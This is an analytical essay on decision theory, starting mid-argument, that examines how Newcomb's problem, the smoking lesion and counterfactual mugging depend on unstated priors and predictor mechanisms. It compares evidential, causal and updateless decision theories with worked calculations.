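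Both players maximise expected utility correctly in the game they think they are playing. The remaining step is to show that the woman can't be playing both. Suppose the predictor has an accuracy α above one half, the same for both choices, and she one-boxes with probability p. The joint distribution is then:

| | She one-boxes | She two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor forecasts one-boxing | αp | (1 − α)(1 − p) |
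| Predictor forecasts two-boxing | (1 − α)p | α(1 − p) |

Realist assumes that her choice has the same distribution under either forecast, so the ratio of the left-hand cell to the right-hand cell must be the same in both rows:

αp / ((1 − α)(1 − p)) = (1 − α)p / (α(1 − p))

If p is strictly between 0 and 1, we can cancel it, which leaves α² = (1 − α)². This is true only if α is one half. For example, if the predictor is 90% accurate and the woman chooses by tossing a coin, she one-boxes in 90% of the cases where the predictor forecast one-boxing and in 10% of the others. Under Realist, those two percentages must be equal. The conflict is starker with a perfect predictor, because each row contains only one kind of choice.

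Two exceptions remain, p = 0 and p = 1, which are the two choices that people argue about. If she is certain to two-box, or certain to one-box, her choice has the same distribution under every forecast that has positive probability. Wolpert and Benford deal with these cases separately. With a perfect predictor, p = 1 makes a forecast of one-boxing certain and p = 0 makes a forecast of two-boxing certain. So her strategy fixes P(g), although Realist assumed that the predictor set it without regard to her. Conversely, they also argue that if she really can two-box with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast, her strategy prevents anyone from predicting her perfectly.

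They conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed" because it doesn't specify which game the player is in, and that it has a unique correct answer once the game is specified. They also call the stipulation of perfect prediction a distraction, since the two games conflict at any accuracy above one half. They are right about the conflict, but the accuracy still affects what Fearful should do. At 50.01%, one-boxing is worth $500,100 and two-boxing is worth $500,900, so even Fearful should take both boxes.

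In a footnote they consider a woman who can choose which of the two games to play. If the predictor in Realist's game forecasts one-boxing with a probability above 0.999, she should pick that game and two-box. Otherwise she should pick Fearful's game, with its perfect predictor, and one-box. They note that this probability isn't in the story either.

The paper also reverses the order of events. The two factorisations don't refer to time, so g could be a report by an observer who tries to see the woman's choice after she has made it. Fearful now worries that the observer has good eyesight, while Realist is confident that she can hide her choice completely. Described like this, Realist's confidence looks hard to justify. But two-boxers argue that nothing she does can change the contents of the box because someone has already filled it, and in the reversed story the box hasn't been filled when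 she chooses.

Maitzen and Wilson make a more radical charge than Wolpert and Benford, that the problem is ill-formed because trying to set it up leads to a regress. To face Newcomb's problem, the woman must at least believe that the contents of Box B depend on a prediction of her choice. But that choice is itself a choice between boxes whose contents depend on a prediction of her choice, so we have to ask again which choice is meant. On this view, the problem is never fully specified, so the rival answers have no definite problem to answer.

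The regress may be avoidable. She can have a belief about "this choice" without spelling out every layer of its description, much as someone can promise to keep this very promise secret. If the chooser were a computer program, a predictor could run a copy of it in front of a copy of the boxes without describing the choice. Wolpert and Benford's objection is harder to answer because it needs only a joint distribution over two variables.

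### A common cause

A causal theorist would reply to Wolpert and Benford that the story does stipulate how the variables are connected. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor "has already made her prediction and left", and Box B "is now empty or full", so the woman's choice has no effect on what is in it. Wolpert and Benford concede part of this in a footnote. They note that an ordinary game in which the woman moves first and the predictor responds would contradict Newcomb's stipulation about who moves first. This conflict is one of their reasons for using an extended kind of game theory to represent Fearful.

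If the choice has no effect on the box, CDT uses the same probability for both options, x, that the million is there. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000x, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of x, so someone who follows CDT doesn't need to know x, the predictor's accuracy, or the proportion of forecasts that are of one-boxing. The ambiguity in "90%" therefore affects EDT but not CDT.

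The causal theorist must then explain how the predictor can be right so often if the woman's choice and the forecast don't affect each other. Wolpert and Benford's Realist can't explain this, because he treats the two as statistically independent. Since P(y) · P(g | y) equals P(g) · P(y | g), the choice is independent of the forecast exactly when the forecast is independent of the choice, and such a forecast is no better than a guess. Realist's independence assumption therefore contradicts the assumption that the predictor is good.

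Causal independence, however, is a weaker assumption than statistical independence, and it is compatible with a good predictor. Suppose half of all people have a one-boxing temperament, the other half have a two-boxing temperament, and everyone acts in character. The predictor interviews the players the day before the game and judges each one's temperament correctly nine times in ten. The forecast and the choice then agree 90% of the time because both depend on the player's temperament, though neither causes the other.

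Now suppose there is no interview. Half the players one-box and half two-box. An accomplice watches each choice through a poor camera, misjudges one in ten, and then fills Box B only if the player seemed to one-box. The joint distribution of choice and contents is the same as with the interview. One-boxing with a full box and two-boxing with an empty box each have probability 0.45, and the other two combinations each have probability 0.05.

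| | EDT: one-box | EDT: two-box | CDT: one-box | CDT: two-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview the day before | $900,000 | $101,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Camera and accomplice | $900,000 | $101,000 | $900,000 | $101,000 |

Part of Wolpert and Benford's diagnosis still holds after this comparison. The four joint probabilities don't determine what a follower of CDT should do, just as the pass rates didn't in the exam example. But the other part, that the problem has one correct answer once someone has specified the structure, looks mistaken. The interview story is fully specified, with a complete causal graph and a number for everything, and EDT and CDT still recommend opposite choices.

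Wolpert and Benford could reply that the woman in the interview story isn't free, since her temperament settles what she will do. Their Realist understands freedom as the ability to make one's choice statistically independent of the forecast, and she can't do that. A causal theorist doesn't have to understand freedom this way. CDT compares her two acts by what each would bring about, given whatever is already in the box, and this comparison is possible even if an observer could have predicted her choice. The disagreement is then about the rule for choosing rather than the missing structure.

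The paper *Two-boxing is irrational* accepts everything in the usual set-up and attacks two-boxing by asking what a two-boxer could be aiming at. Once she thinks she will two-box, she expects to get only $1,000. Her choice could be justified only by the aim of getting more than she would if she were to one-box, and the paper argues that she cannot intelligibly have this aim. Like the calculations above, the paper assumes that her utility rises in proportion to the money.

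A causal theorist will answer that this aim is the right one, since it is the only one her choice can promote. One-boxers end up richer on average, but a two-boxer who finds Box B empty would have got nothing if she had left Box A behind. Both sides can agree about every probability in the interview story and still disagree about this, so more detail about the predictor would not settle the dispute.

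*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) offers another way to read a graph with a common cause. It extends causal decision networks by representing the chooser as a computation, which other processes may resemble. If the predictor forecasts her choice by working through the same computation, the computation's result lies upstream of both the forecast and the act. CDT evaluates the acts by varying only what happens downstream of the act. Yudkowsky's theory instead varies the computation's result, which also changes the forecast, so it recommends one-boxing.

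This arrangement differs from both Fearful's and Realist's, because no arrow runs backwards from the woman's act to the forecast, yet the two are not independent. A causal theorist could draw the same graph and disagree only about which node the woman should regard herself as deciding. But the recommendation now depends on what the common cause is. A temperament that merely tends to go with one-boxing would not support the recommendation that a shared computation does, so the reader has to know how the predictor makes her forecasts.

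### How the predictor does it

Versions of the story rarely explain how the predictor succeeds. They call it a superior being or a supercomputer and mention an impressive record. *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test*, another LessWrong post, suggests that readers give rival answers because they fill in the missing explanation differently. Two-boxers see a very good psychologist whose success is compatible with ordinary causes, while one-boxers conclude from the same record that something beyond ordinary psychology is going on. To bring out the difference, the post replaces the superintelligence with a PhD student from the local university who has somehow got 1,000 predictions right, and asks whether we would treat the student the same way.

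Some readers probably do reason like this, but it can't explain all the disagreement. The interviewer in the temperament story is an ordinary psychologist, and a follower of EDT will one-box against him without believing anything strange about the world. The gap matters more to people who use UDT or its relatives, because they need to know whether a different policy would have changed the forecast. In Newcomb's problem the woman observes nothing that depends on the forecast before she chooses, so her only policies are to one-box and to two-box. In the table, we hold the accuracy at 90% and change only the method. We assume that the woman applies the 90% to herself and is sure that she isn't part of a simulation.

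| How the forecast and the choice come to match | EDT | CDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accomplice sees her choose, then fills the box | one-box | one-box | one-box |
| The predictor runs a good model of her decision procedure | one-box | two-box | one-box |
| The predictor looks up a birth record that correlates with people's choices | one-box | two-box | two-box |

In the bottom row, the woman has never seen the record. If half the records lead to a forecast of one-boxing, her expected payoff under UDT is $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, because the record is the same whatever policy she adopts. In the row where the predictor models her decision procedure, a policy of one-boxing leads to a forecast of one-boxing nine times in ten, so the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The phrase "a reliable predictor" doesn't specify which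 of these two rows applies.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* contains a clear example of a reader making it. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, is close to UDT and asks which output of the agent's own decision procedure would have the best results. The post attributes the predictor's reliability to an accurate model of the agent. It compares her to someone who knows that a calculator does addition, and so can predict that it will display 76 for 34 + 42 by working out the sum herself. If the predictor and the agent are computing the same function, they must get the same answer, and the post concludes that one-boxing has to be correct.

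Given that assumption, the conclusion follows for FDT. But the version of the story that the post quotes includes only a 99% track record and a predictor who has left the room. The post adds the model of the agent, then refers to it as an assumption. It is a sensible guess about how anyone could achieve such a record, and it may well be what Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind. If we guessed instead that the predictor was using birth records, FDT would take both boxes.

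The post goes on to make a stronger claim, which matters to CDT as well. If the predictor simulates the woman, then the simulated woman sees the same boxes and can't tell that she is in a simulation, so the real one can't rule it out either. Let s be her probability that she is the simulated one, and suppose she cares only about how much money the real one gets. If she is the simulated one, one-boxing causes the predictor to put a million in the box. If she is the real one, two-boxing gains $1,000. CDT then recommends one-boxing whenever

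1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s)

which means whenever s is greater than 1/1001. A causal theorist who puts the chance at even a half of one percent should leave Box A alone.

Not all commenters on the post accepted that s has to be substantial. One of them, discussing a variant in which the chooser knows about a bomb in one of the boxes, replaced the simulation with a predictor who carefully analyses the chooser's brain. The chooser would then have no reason to think that a second, simulated chooser exists, but FDT's advice would apparently be the same. Another replied that simulation is a separate issue and that FDT doesn't depend on it. A commenter in the same discussion observed that if the problem doesn't specify when the predictor leaves a note and whether the note is true, "you would need to apply some prior distribution". Newcomb's original problem likewise requires a prior over how the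 prediction is made.

The causal stipulation can become a matter of probability if the agent doesn't know that it is true. In Wolpert and Benford's version, a wise being "tells you" what it has done with the money. In Yudkowsky and Soares's, the predictor "claims" to have filled the box according to the predictor's forecast. A reader can treat these words as stipulating the rules. But if the agent has only the predictor's word, she might wonder whether there is a trapdoor under Box B and someone waiting to see what she does.

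Let t be the probability that the box still responds to her choice, so that it ends up full if she one-boxes and empty if she two-boxes. With probability 1 − t, the contents are already settled. One-boxing gains $999,000 in the first case and loses $1,000 in the second, so CDT recommends it when

999,000t > 1,000(1 − t)

and this is true whenever t is above 0.001. At t = 0.01, one-boxing is better by $9,000. Causal theorists who say that they would two-box are therefore treating the order of events as something the woman knows for certain, or very nearly so. They are entitled to, if the storyteller has stipulated that she knows it. A person who was really standing in front of the boxes, with a stranger's assurance and a great deal of money at stake, would have to be more than 99.9% sure that there was no trick.

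## The smoking lesion and the track record: from frequencies to one agent's prior

In the interview version of Newcomb's problem, the player's temperament affects both her choice and the contents of the box. The smoking lesion has the same structure but no predictor. *Smoking Lesion*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes a world in which smoking does not cause lung cancer, but a genetic lesion tends to cause both. Once we know whether someone has the lesion, learning that she smokes doesn't change our estimate of her chance of cancer. A woman who would rather smoke than not, with or without cancer, has to decide whether to smoke. On the usual view, she should smoke according to CDT and abstain according to EDT.

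The lesion story and a predictor's track record both describe what happened to other people. EDT uses this woman's own conditional probabilities, so someone has to decide how the statistics apply to her.

### From a population to one smoker

The entry gives no figures. Suppose that 20% of people carry the gene, that 90% of carriers and 10% of other people smoke, and that cancer strikes 80% of carriers and 1% of the others. A thousand people would then divide like this:

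| | Carriers | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Smoke and get cancer | 144 | 0.8 | 144.8 |
| Abstain | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Abstain and get cancer | 16 | 7.2 | 23.2 |

About 56% of smokers and 3% of abstainers get cancer. Suppose smoking adds 10 to the woman's utility and cancer subtracts 100. If she applies these cancer rates to herself, EDT scores smoking at −46 and abstaining at −3. CDT uses the overall cancer rate, 16.8%, for both acts, so it scores smoking at −6.8 and abstaining at −16.8.

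EDT's figures would be right for a stranger if all we knew about her was whether she smoked. The woman knows more than that about herself, probably including whether she wants a cigarette.

Suppose the gene makes people smoke only by giving them a craving. Whether or not they carry the gene, 95% of people with the craving smoke, and 5% of people without it do. To keep the smoking rates at 90% and 10%, the craving has to occur in 17 out of 18 carriers and one out of 18 non-carriers. In a population of 18,000, 3,400 carriers and 800 non-carriers then have the craving. A woman who notices the craving should therefore think it 81% likely that she carries the gene and 65% likely that she will get cancer.

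These probabilities are the same whether she smokes or abstains. EDT now gives −55 to smoking and −65 to abstaining, so it recommends smoking, although her chance of cancer is much higher than she thought before she noticed the craving.

Philosophers call this the tickle defence of EDT, after an imagined tickle that would reveal the common cause. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains how Ellery Eells extended it to agents who feel no tickle. Eells assumed that a common cause can make a rational person choose an act only through beliefs and desires that make the act look best to her. If she believes this and knows her own beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about the cause. Eells used the word "metatickle" for a fact about her beliefs and desires that plays the role of the tickle.

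The story leaves open whether the gene also makes the craving harder to resist. Suppose that among people with the craving, 95% of carriers smoke but half of non-carriers do. (The overall smoking rates can stay the same if slightly more of the non-carriers without the craving smoke.) A woman who has noticed her craving then faces a 71% chance of cancer if she smokes and a 25% chance if she abstains. Under EDT, she should again abstain. To use the tickle defence, a reader has to supply a fact about where in the process the gene acts.

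### Jeffrey's smoker

In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the idea that a gene might incline its carriers both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In *Decision*, Richard Jeffrey imagines a smoker who believes this and is 30% confident that she has the bad version of the gene. With his other figures, her probability of cancer is 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits, and continuing scores 1.8 below quitting. If she learned which version she had, continuing would score more than 4 above quitting in either case.

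Jeffrey concludes that a smoker who accepts Fisher's hypothesis would be foolish to quit. As in the argument for two-boxing, the reason is that the recommended act would be better in every state. Jeffrey avoids giving up EDT by denying that the smoker faces a real decision. In his version the gene commits her to continuing with a probability of either 90% or 50%, and she can't choose which. She is "trying to discover how [her mind] is already made up". He adds that people who have repeatedly "quit" will easily recognise this.

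He also explains what goes wrong when she uses population rates as her own probabilities. In an ordinary decision, the probability of an effect given an act stays fixed while the agent makes up her mind. If she believes Fisher, the probabilities given the gene stay fixed instead, and the probability of cancer given smoking changes with her confidence that she carries the gene. In the example with 20% carriers, EDT recommends smoking if her probability of carrying the gene is below about 1.6% or above about 98.4%. A genetic test would have to be nearly conclusive to change EDT's advice, but noticing a craving changes it even though she remains 19% confident that she is not a carrier.

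Someone who prefers EDT because it recommends one-boxing may not welcome this defence, since a metatickle would also make EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Brian Skyrms raised a different difficulty, which Huttegger sets out. Suppose an undecided player keeps shifting towards the act that currently scores higher, and the connection between her act and the forecast weakens as she becomes surer what she will do. She first leans towards one box, because the connection is still strong. She stops when it has weakened so much that the two acts score the same. By then she is almost certain to one-box, although her deliberation has removed most of the correlation.

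Huttegger offers other models of deliberation that avoid this obstacle and concludes that EDT and CDT conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective. The woman whose gene weakens her resistance seems to be such an agent.

### Can an agent following EDT believe the story?

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski calls the original problem ill-posed. The lesion supposedly makes people more likely to smoke, but agents who follow EDT aren't inclined to smoke in this problem, so there would be no such correlation among them. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *tobytrem's Shortform* makes the same objection to using the problem to test CDT. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the statistics are false. If only the woman follows it, she is an exception and would be wrong to apply the statistics to herself.

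One reply is that the gene could change people's tastes and leave their decision procedure alone. Everyone could then follow CDT, with carriers usually smoking because they enjoy it and other people usually abstaining because they don't. But a woman who knows her own tastes has her tickle, so a reader who wants EDT to abstain has to assume she doesn't know about a taste that is guiding her choice. The story doesn't specify whether she knows. In a discussion of *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, someone asked whether the agents could simply check if they enjoy smoking, and was told that they can in some versions and not in others.

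Demski builds this ignorance into his "steelman", the strongest version he can give of an argument he thinks has failed. A factory makes equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to destroy every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and every robot values being destroyed at −100. Each robot uses its own utilities to calculate what to do, but the part of it that holds beliefs has no access to them, so the robot can learn its type only from what it does.

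Demski supposes that each robot occasionally smokes at random, which gives EDT a conditional probability to use. If smoke-lovers smoked no more often than that, smoking would not be evidence of destruction, so they would all choose to smoke. But if they all smoked, it would be a near-certain sign of destruction, so they would stop. They therefore settle on a rate in between. By one commenter's formula, if the others smoke 1% of the time, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5% of the time. Smoking then raises a robot's probability of being on the hunter's list from about 50% to 60%, and this increase offsets the pleasure of smoking. The rate also depends on how many of the robots are smoke-lovers. If 95% were, just over half of the smoke-lovers would smoke.

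CDT tells every smoke-lover to smoke, which seems right, because abstaining doesn't take anyone off the list. Demski says that choosing a policy in advance doesn't help EDT either, since there is no useful state of greater ignorance in which to make the choice. He admits that the robots are badly designed, but he thinks they are a reasonable model of one way people don't know their own values.

Another commenter used the same robots against CDT. Suppose smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter will kill, but −90 to one that survives, because it makes survivors ill. Abstaining is worth 0, and the other type would never smoke. A smoke-lover following CDT gives itself an even chance of being on the list, so smoking scores −40 and it abstains. A smoke-lover following EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would smoke, so if it smokes, it is certainly on the list and will gain 10. It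 therefore smokes, and it does better than under CDT because every smoke-lover is in fact on the list.

A third commenter defended CDT with an example about a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. Someone who can't tell whether she is good or evil should leave the sword alone if half the people in her society are evil. She might notice a warm feeling at the thought of holding it and conclude that she is good, but she can't make that observation in the problem as stated.

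The commenter who reversed the case thought the calculation was at fault. Each robot is unsure which type it is, yet it uses its own utilities to value the outcomes for both types. If it instead used each type's utilities when considering the possibility that it was that type, both types would get the same scores, and a robot's choice would be no evidence of its type. This diagnosis seems correct, because the robots include information about their own type in the utilities but leave it out of the probabilities. The example therefore shows less about EDT than about agents who base their calculations on a fact they don't believe.

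The same thread contains a clearer case of an agent applying the wrong statistics to itself. An agent may attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. Success is initially 50% likely, but the agent can first run a computation that changes this to 1% or 99% and lowers its payoff by 10. Computing first, and trying only if the result is 99%, is worth 34.5. If agents normally do this, almost everyone who tries will succeed, so trying without computing appears to be worth 89. The commenter who proposed the case thought EDT would therefore try without computing. Demski replied that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including that it hasn't run the computation. Its probability of success is therefore 50%, and trying is worth −450. The commenter then largely conceded.

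Statisticians call the group whose frequencies an agent uses for its own prior a reference class. The right class is obvious in the mission case, because the agent knows exactly how it differs from the others who tried, but it is much less obvious for a predictor's track record.

### A thousand correct predictions

In Nozick's original version, which Jeffrey quotes, the being has often been right about what you would choose. It has also had many successes with other people who faced these same boxes, a good number of whom resemble you. Nozick then stipulates that you are almost certain its prediction about you will be correct. If a later version of the story keeps the record but drops this stipulation, the reader has to infer the near-certainty from the record.

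Suppose the predictor has made 1,000 predictions, all of them correct, and only five were about people who one-boxed. Let Box A contain $900,000 instead of $1,000, and let Box B contain $1,000,000 or nothing, as before. If the predictor's accuracy is a₁ for one-boxing and a₂ for two-boxing, EDT gives

EU(one-box) = 1,000,000a₁

EU(two-box) = 900,000 + 1,000,000(1 − a₂)

One-boxing is better if a₁ + a₂ is above 1.9.

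Laplace's rule is a standard way to turn a record into a probability. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. An accuracy of a produces n successes in a row with probability aⁿ, so after such a run the probability of another success is

∫ aⁿ⁺¹ da / ∫ aⁿ da = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The rule doesn't specify which predictions belong in the run. She can pool all 1,000, or she can split them into 995 about two-boxers and five about one-boxers.

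| | a₁ | a₂ | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1001/1002 | 1001/1002 | $999,002 | $900,998 |
| Split | 6/7 | 996/997 | $857,143 | $901,003 |

Under EDT, she takes one box if she pools the record and both boxes if she splits it. If Box A held only $1,000, she would take one box either way.

Splitting completely is hard to justify here. The predictor picked out the only five one-boxers among a thousand people. Five names chosen at random would match them about once in eight trillion attempts, so the record as a whole is strong evidence that the predictor can tell one-boxers from two-boxers. Splitting discards this evidence by treating successes with two-boxers as irrelevant to one-boxers. If she counted all 995 successes with two-boxers as just four extra successes with one-boxers, a₁ would rise to 10/11 and EDT would one-box.

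Pooling can also mislead her. The five one-boxers might have announced their intentions in advance, and then the predictor's success with them would be weak evidence of how well it would predict her choice. She could also narrow the class further, to people who have studied the problem and follow EDT. If the record contains nobody like that, Laplace's rule gives 1/2 for both accuracies, so under EDT she takes both boxes, even if Box A contains only a dollar.

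A different model makes a long record count against one-boxing. Jeffrey suggests treating the choice and the forecast as two tickets drawn from the same urn, which contains "one box" and "two boxes" tickets in unknown proportions. If all proportions are equally likely, the agent's ticket matches the predictor's with probability 2/3. Now suppose she has already seen 997 tickets from the urn, all for two boxes. She has learned so much about the urn that her own ticket changes the probability of a one-box forecast by only one in a thousand. With $1,000 in Box A, EDT is then indifferent. Jeffrey reaches the same distribution by letting the agent's opinion shift as she deliberates. In this model she learns from the record what people tend to choose, whereas in the calculation with Laplace's rule she learned how accurate the predictor is. Her own choice therefore gives her little further evidence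 about the forecast.

### How the predictor gets it right

How much of the record she should apply to herself depends on how the predictor works. Suppose it runs an accurate simulation of each player. The 995 successes with two-boxers are then tests of the same equipment that will simulate her, and there is little reason to expect it to fail with one-boxers, so pooling is reasonable. A craving or inclination that she notices in herself will also appear in the simulation, which will probably still reach the same decision she does, so noticing it needn't remove the correlation.

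Suppose there are two towns of equal size. In North Town 99% of people one-box, in South Town 99% two-box, and the predictor forecasts whatever is usual in the player's town. It is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, but these accuracies don't settle what EDT recommends, because the player may know which town she lives in. If she knows she lives in South Town, she also knows that the forecast was two-boxing. She will get nothing if she one-boxes, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Once she knows her town, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast, just as smoking gives no further evidence about the lesion to someone who already knows about their craving.

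A brain scan falls between these cases. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, describes an evil genius who scanned your brain several years ago and has since given you an envelope containing a cheque. You can choose whether to pay her £1,000. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay, and for £1,000 if she predicted that you wouldn't. She has made predictions about thousands of other people and was right about 60% of the time, both for those who paid and for those who didn't. Gallow also stipulates that you are 60% sure she is right about you, whichever you do. With these probabilities, the expected value under EDT is £599,400 for paying and £400,600 for refusing.

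Without that last stipulation, readers could disagree about whether the 60% applies to you, as the essays Gallow reviews show. José Luis Bermúdez argues that in realistic cases you could find out whatever is readily available about the prediction before choosing, and you would then learn nothing new from your act. Reuben Stern suggests that someone subject to the norms of rational choice should think she may be one of the few people whom the genius can't predict. James Joyce defines Newcomb's problem so that the frequency does apply to you, since you face the problem only if you are certain that your act will match an earlier state of your brain, with which the prediction is correlated. Gallow points out that this dispute matters only to followers of EDT, because followers of CDT won't pay whether or not anyone can predict them.

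| Backstory | What the forecast depends on | Do successes with two-boxers bear on one-boxers? | What could remove the correlation for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | her reasoning and what goes into it | strongly | evidence that the simulation differs from her |
| Old brain scan | her inclinations at the time | if the scan reads both kinds equally well | knowing those inclinations, or having changed since |
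| Demographic guess | the group she belongs to | hardly, if they come from different groups | knowing her group |

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski gives these details weight because an agent has to learn which problem it faces, and a backstory describes the evidence it could learn from. Storytellers tend to treat the details as decoration, and Demski grants that from one perspective they are "irrelevant fluff".

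The details can change even what EDT recommends. In the $900,000 problem, the story could add that the predictor simulates people, or that it bases its predictions on their home towns and the woman comes from a town of two-boxers. Either addition is compatible with the thousand correct predictions. EDT recommends taking one box if the predictor simulates people, and both boxes if it uses home towns.

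## Counterfactual mugging: giving odds to a coin that has already landed

In Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, the reader has to work out the agent's probabilities from a description of a predictor or a population. In counterfactual mugging, the story gives the odds directly, because the predictor tosses a fair coin. But the agent knows how the coin landed, and the best-known calculation ignores this knowledge.

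Vladimir Nesov posed the problem on LessWrong in 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A predictor, whom he calls Omega, tells a woman that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so the predictor is asking her for $100. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She knows that the predictor is honest and that it can work out what she would do in a situation that never arises. (One commenter pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar problem in 2007, by someone called Korff.)

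Nesov looks at the offer as it would have appeared before the toss. If she is someone who pays, her expected gain is

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

If she is someone who refuses, she gets nothing. He grants that paying seems absurd in her position, and he adds two details that rule out easy reasons to pay. She will never meet the predictor again, so she can't be investing in her reputation. If reality has branches, as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds, the coin lands the same way in almost all of them, so she can't be paying to benefit other versions of herself who saw heads.

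### Two priors for one story

The predictor tells the woman that the coin was fair, what the terms of the offer are, and that the coin landed tails. A prior that includes everything she knows gives tails probability 1. To get Nesov's figure, we have to leave the result of the toss out of the prior but keep the fairness of the coin and the terms of the offer.

| | Heads | Tails | Paying is worth | Refusing is worth |
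|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior with everything she knows | 0 | 1 | −$100 | $0 |
| Prior with the coin retracted | 1/2 | 1/2 | $4,950 | $0 |

A UDT agent refuses to pay under the first prior and pays under the second. EDT and CDT agents refuse under both, because they condition on tails before comparing the two acts, and conditioning the second prior on tails gives the first.

The odds don't have to be even for UDT to pay. If the prior probability of heads is h, paying is worth

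10,000h − 100(1 − h) = 10,100h − 100

which is positive whenever h is above 1/101. With a coin that lands heads one time in 50, paying is worth $102. With one that lands heads one time in 200, it loses $49.50 on average, and UDT refuses even with the coin retracted.

We could also retract her knowledge of the offer. Suppose the prior gives probability e to the predictor playing this game with her, and even odds to the coin if it does. Paying is then worth $4,950e. If e is one in a million, that is about half a cent, which is still better than refusing, provided that nothing else in the prior responds to her policy (a being who rewards people for refusing could reverse the advice). If we retract the offer but keep her knowledge of how the coin landed, paying is worth −$100e. In this simple prior, retracting the offer only multiplies the value of paying by e, so whether she should pay depends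 on whether we also retract her knowledge of the coin.

Readers readily treat the offer as certain when the predictor asks for $100. When a commenter under Nesov's post changed the request to murdering fifteen people, someone replied that the person facing this choice was more likely to have gone insane. Another commenter observed that the same argument could be made about meeting the predictor at all.

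### Grounds for retracting the coin

If the woman had heard about the offer before the toss, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused to pay. On tails she would then rather hand over $100 than lose $1,000, and the predictor would foresee this. Signing would have been worth $4,950 to her. According to the wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging*, people generally agree that she should commit in advance if she can, and they disagree only about what to do if she hasn't. In Nesov's story she couldn't commit in advance because she learned about the game and its result at the same time.

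Some readers think the same reasoning applies without a contract. One commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines the predictor telling her that it would have given her $10,000, but it predicted she would refuse to pay on tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays, and to be that sort of person she has to pay when asked. Another commenter replied that her actual situation is different, because the coin has already landed against her and paying now can't improve her chances. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly rejects FDT's advice about blackmail on the grounds that the better outcome "isn't on the table" any more.

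A third commenter offered an everyday comparison. While you are out, a lottery van comes by with its last two tickets, one of which will win $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you for $100, and it loses. Two people replied that you owe Bob the $100. Others pointed out that Bob is a friend whose help you may want again, and that he might have given you the winnings even if you wouldn't have repaid him for a losing ticket. If so, the comparison fails. Before the draw, a policy of repaying him is worth $4,950 and one of not repaying him is worth $5,000, so under UDT you would keep the money even with the draw retracted. We may well owe Bob his $100, but out of gratitude or fairness, which the woman doesn't owe the predictor.

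Nesov doesn't claim that retracting the coin restores a belief the woman once held. In a later discussion he granted that she never knows about the offer without also knowing the result. He also saw no principled reason to retract only the coin, since UDT ideally retracts everything. He defended this particular retraction on the grounds that it produces a solvable problem, because the story contains all the numbers the calculation needs. That is a good reason for a theorist who wants a clean exercise, but it would be an odd reason for the woman to pay.

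He gave a better one in 2012, in the discussion under Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. Suppose two versions of the woman, one who hears "tails" and one who hears "heads", have to settle on a single strategy. Each sets aside the one bit that distinguishes her from the other, chooses the strategy, and then uses that bit to look up her action in the strategy. This explains why she sets aside the result of the coin toss but not the offer, since both versions know about the offer. It also doesn't require them to have shared this state of knowledge at any earlier time. But it assumes that the woman who heard "tails" has a reason to coordinate with someone who doesn't exist, which a person who refuses to pay will deny.

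Other defenders of paying argue from the story itself. A predictor who demanded $100 without mentioning heads would present a different problem, they say, so this one makes sense only if heads is possible. A critic replied that it is enough that heads could have happened. The critic seems to be right. We need a state for heads to write down the predictor's rule, but the story doesn't fix that state's probability, and the first row of the table sets it to 0.

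The same critic thought it circular to argue that payers do better on average, because the average includes the heads world, and whether to count that world is the point in dispute. The defender replied that the critic was the one reasoning in a circle, since excluding the heads world because the woman asked to pay knows it isn't real assumes that she should judge by what she now knows. He said his own argument wasn't circular because it relies on the fact that people study decision theory to decide how to act in future, when the coin hasn't yet landed. This gives those people a good reason to adopt a policy of paying, but it doesn't help a woman who had never thought about such problems until the predictor arrived.

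*Embedded Agency* (2019) recasts the problem as a card game in which someone really is in the earlier position of not knowing the outcome. Alice receives a high or a low card, with equal probability, and may show it to Bob, who is good at working out how she plays. She then loses p² dollars, where p is Bob's probability that her card is high. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever she gets a high card, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows a card, p stays at 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. Alice therefore does better with a policy of hiding low cards, although it costs her 25 cents whenever she has one.

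Retraction is easier to accept in this game because Alice knew the rules before she saw her card. At that point she actually gave even odds, and she could have chosen her policy. *Embedded Agency* adds that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Alice can do this easily, but the woman in Nesov's story couldn't.

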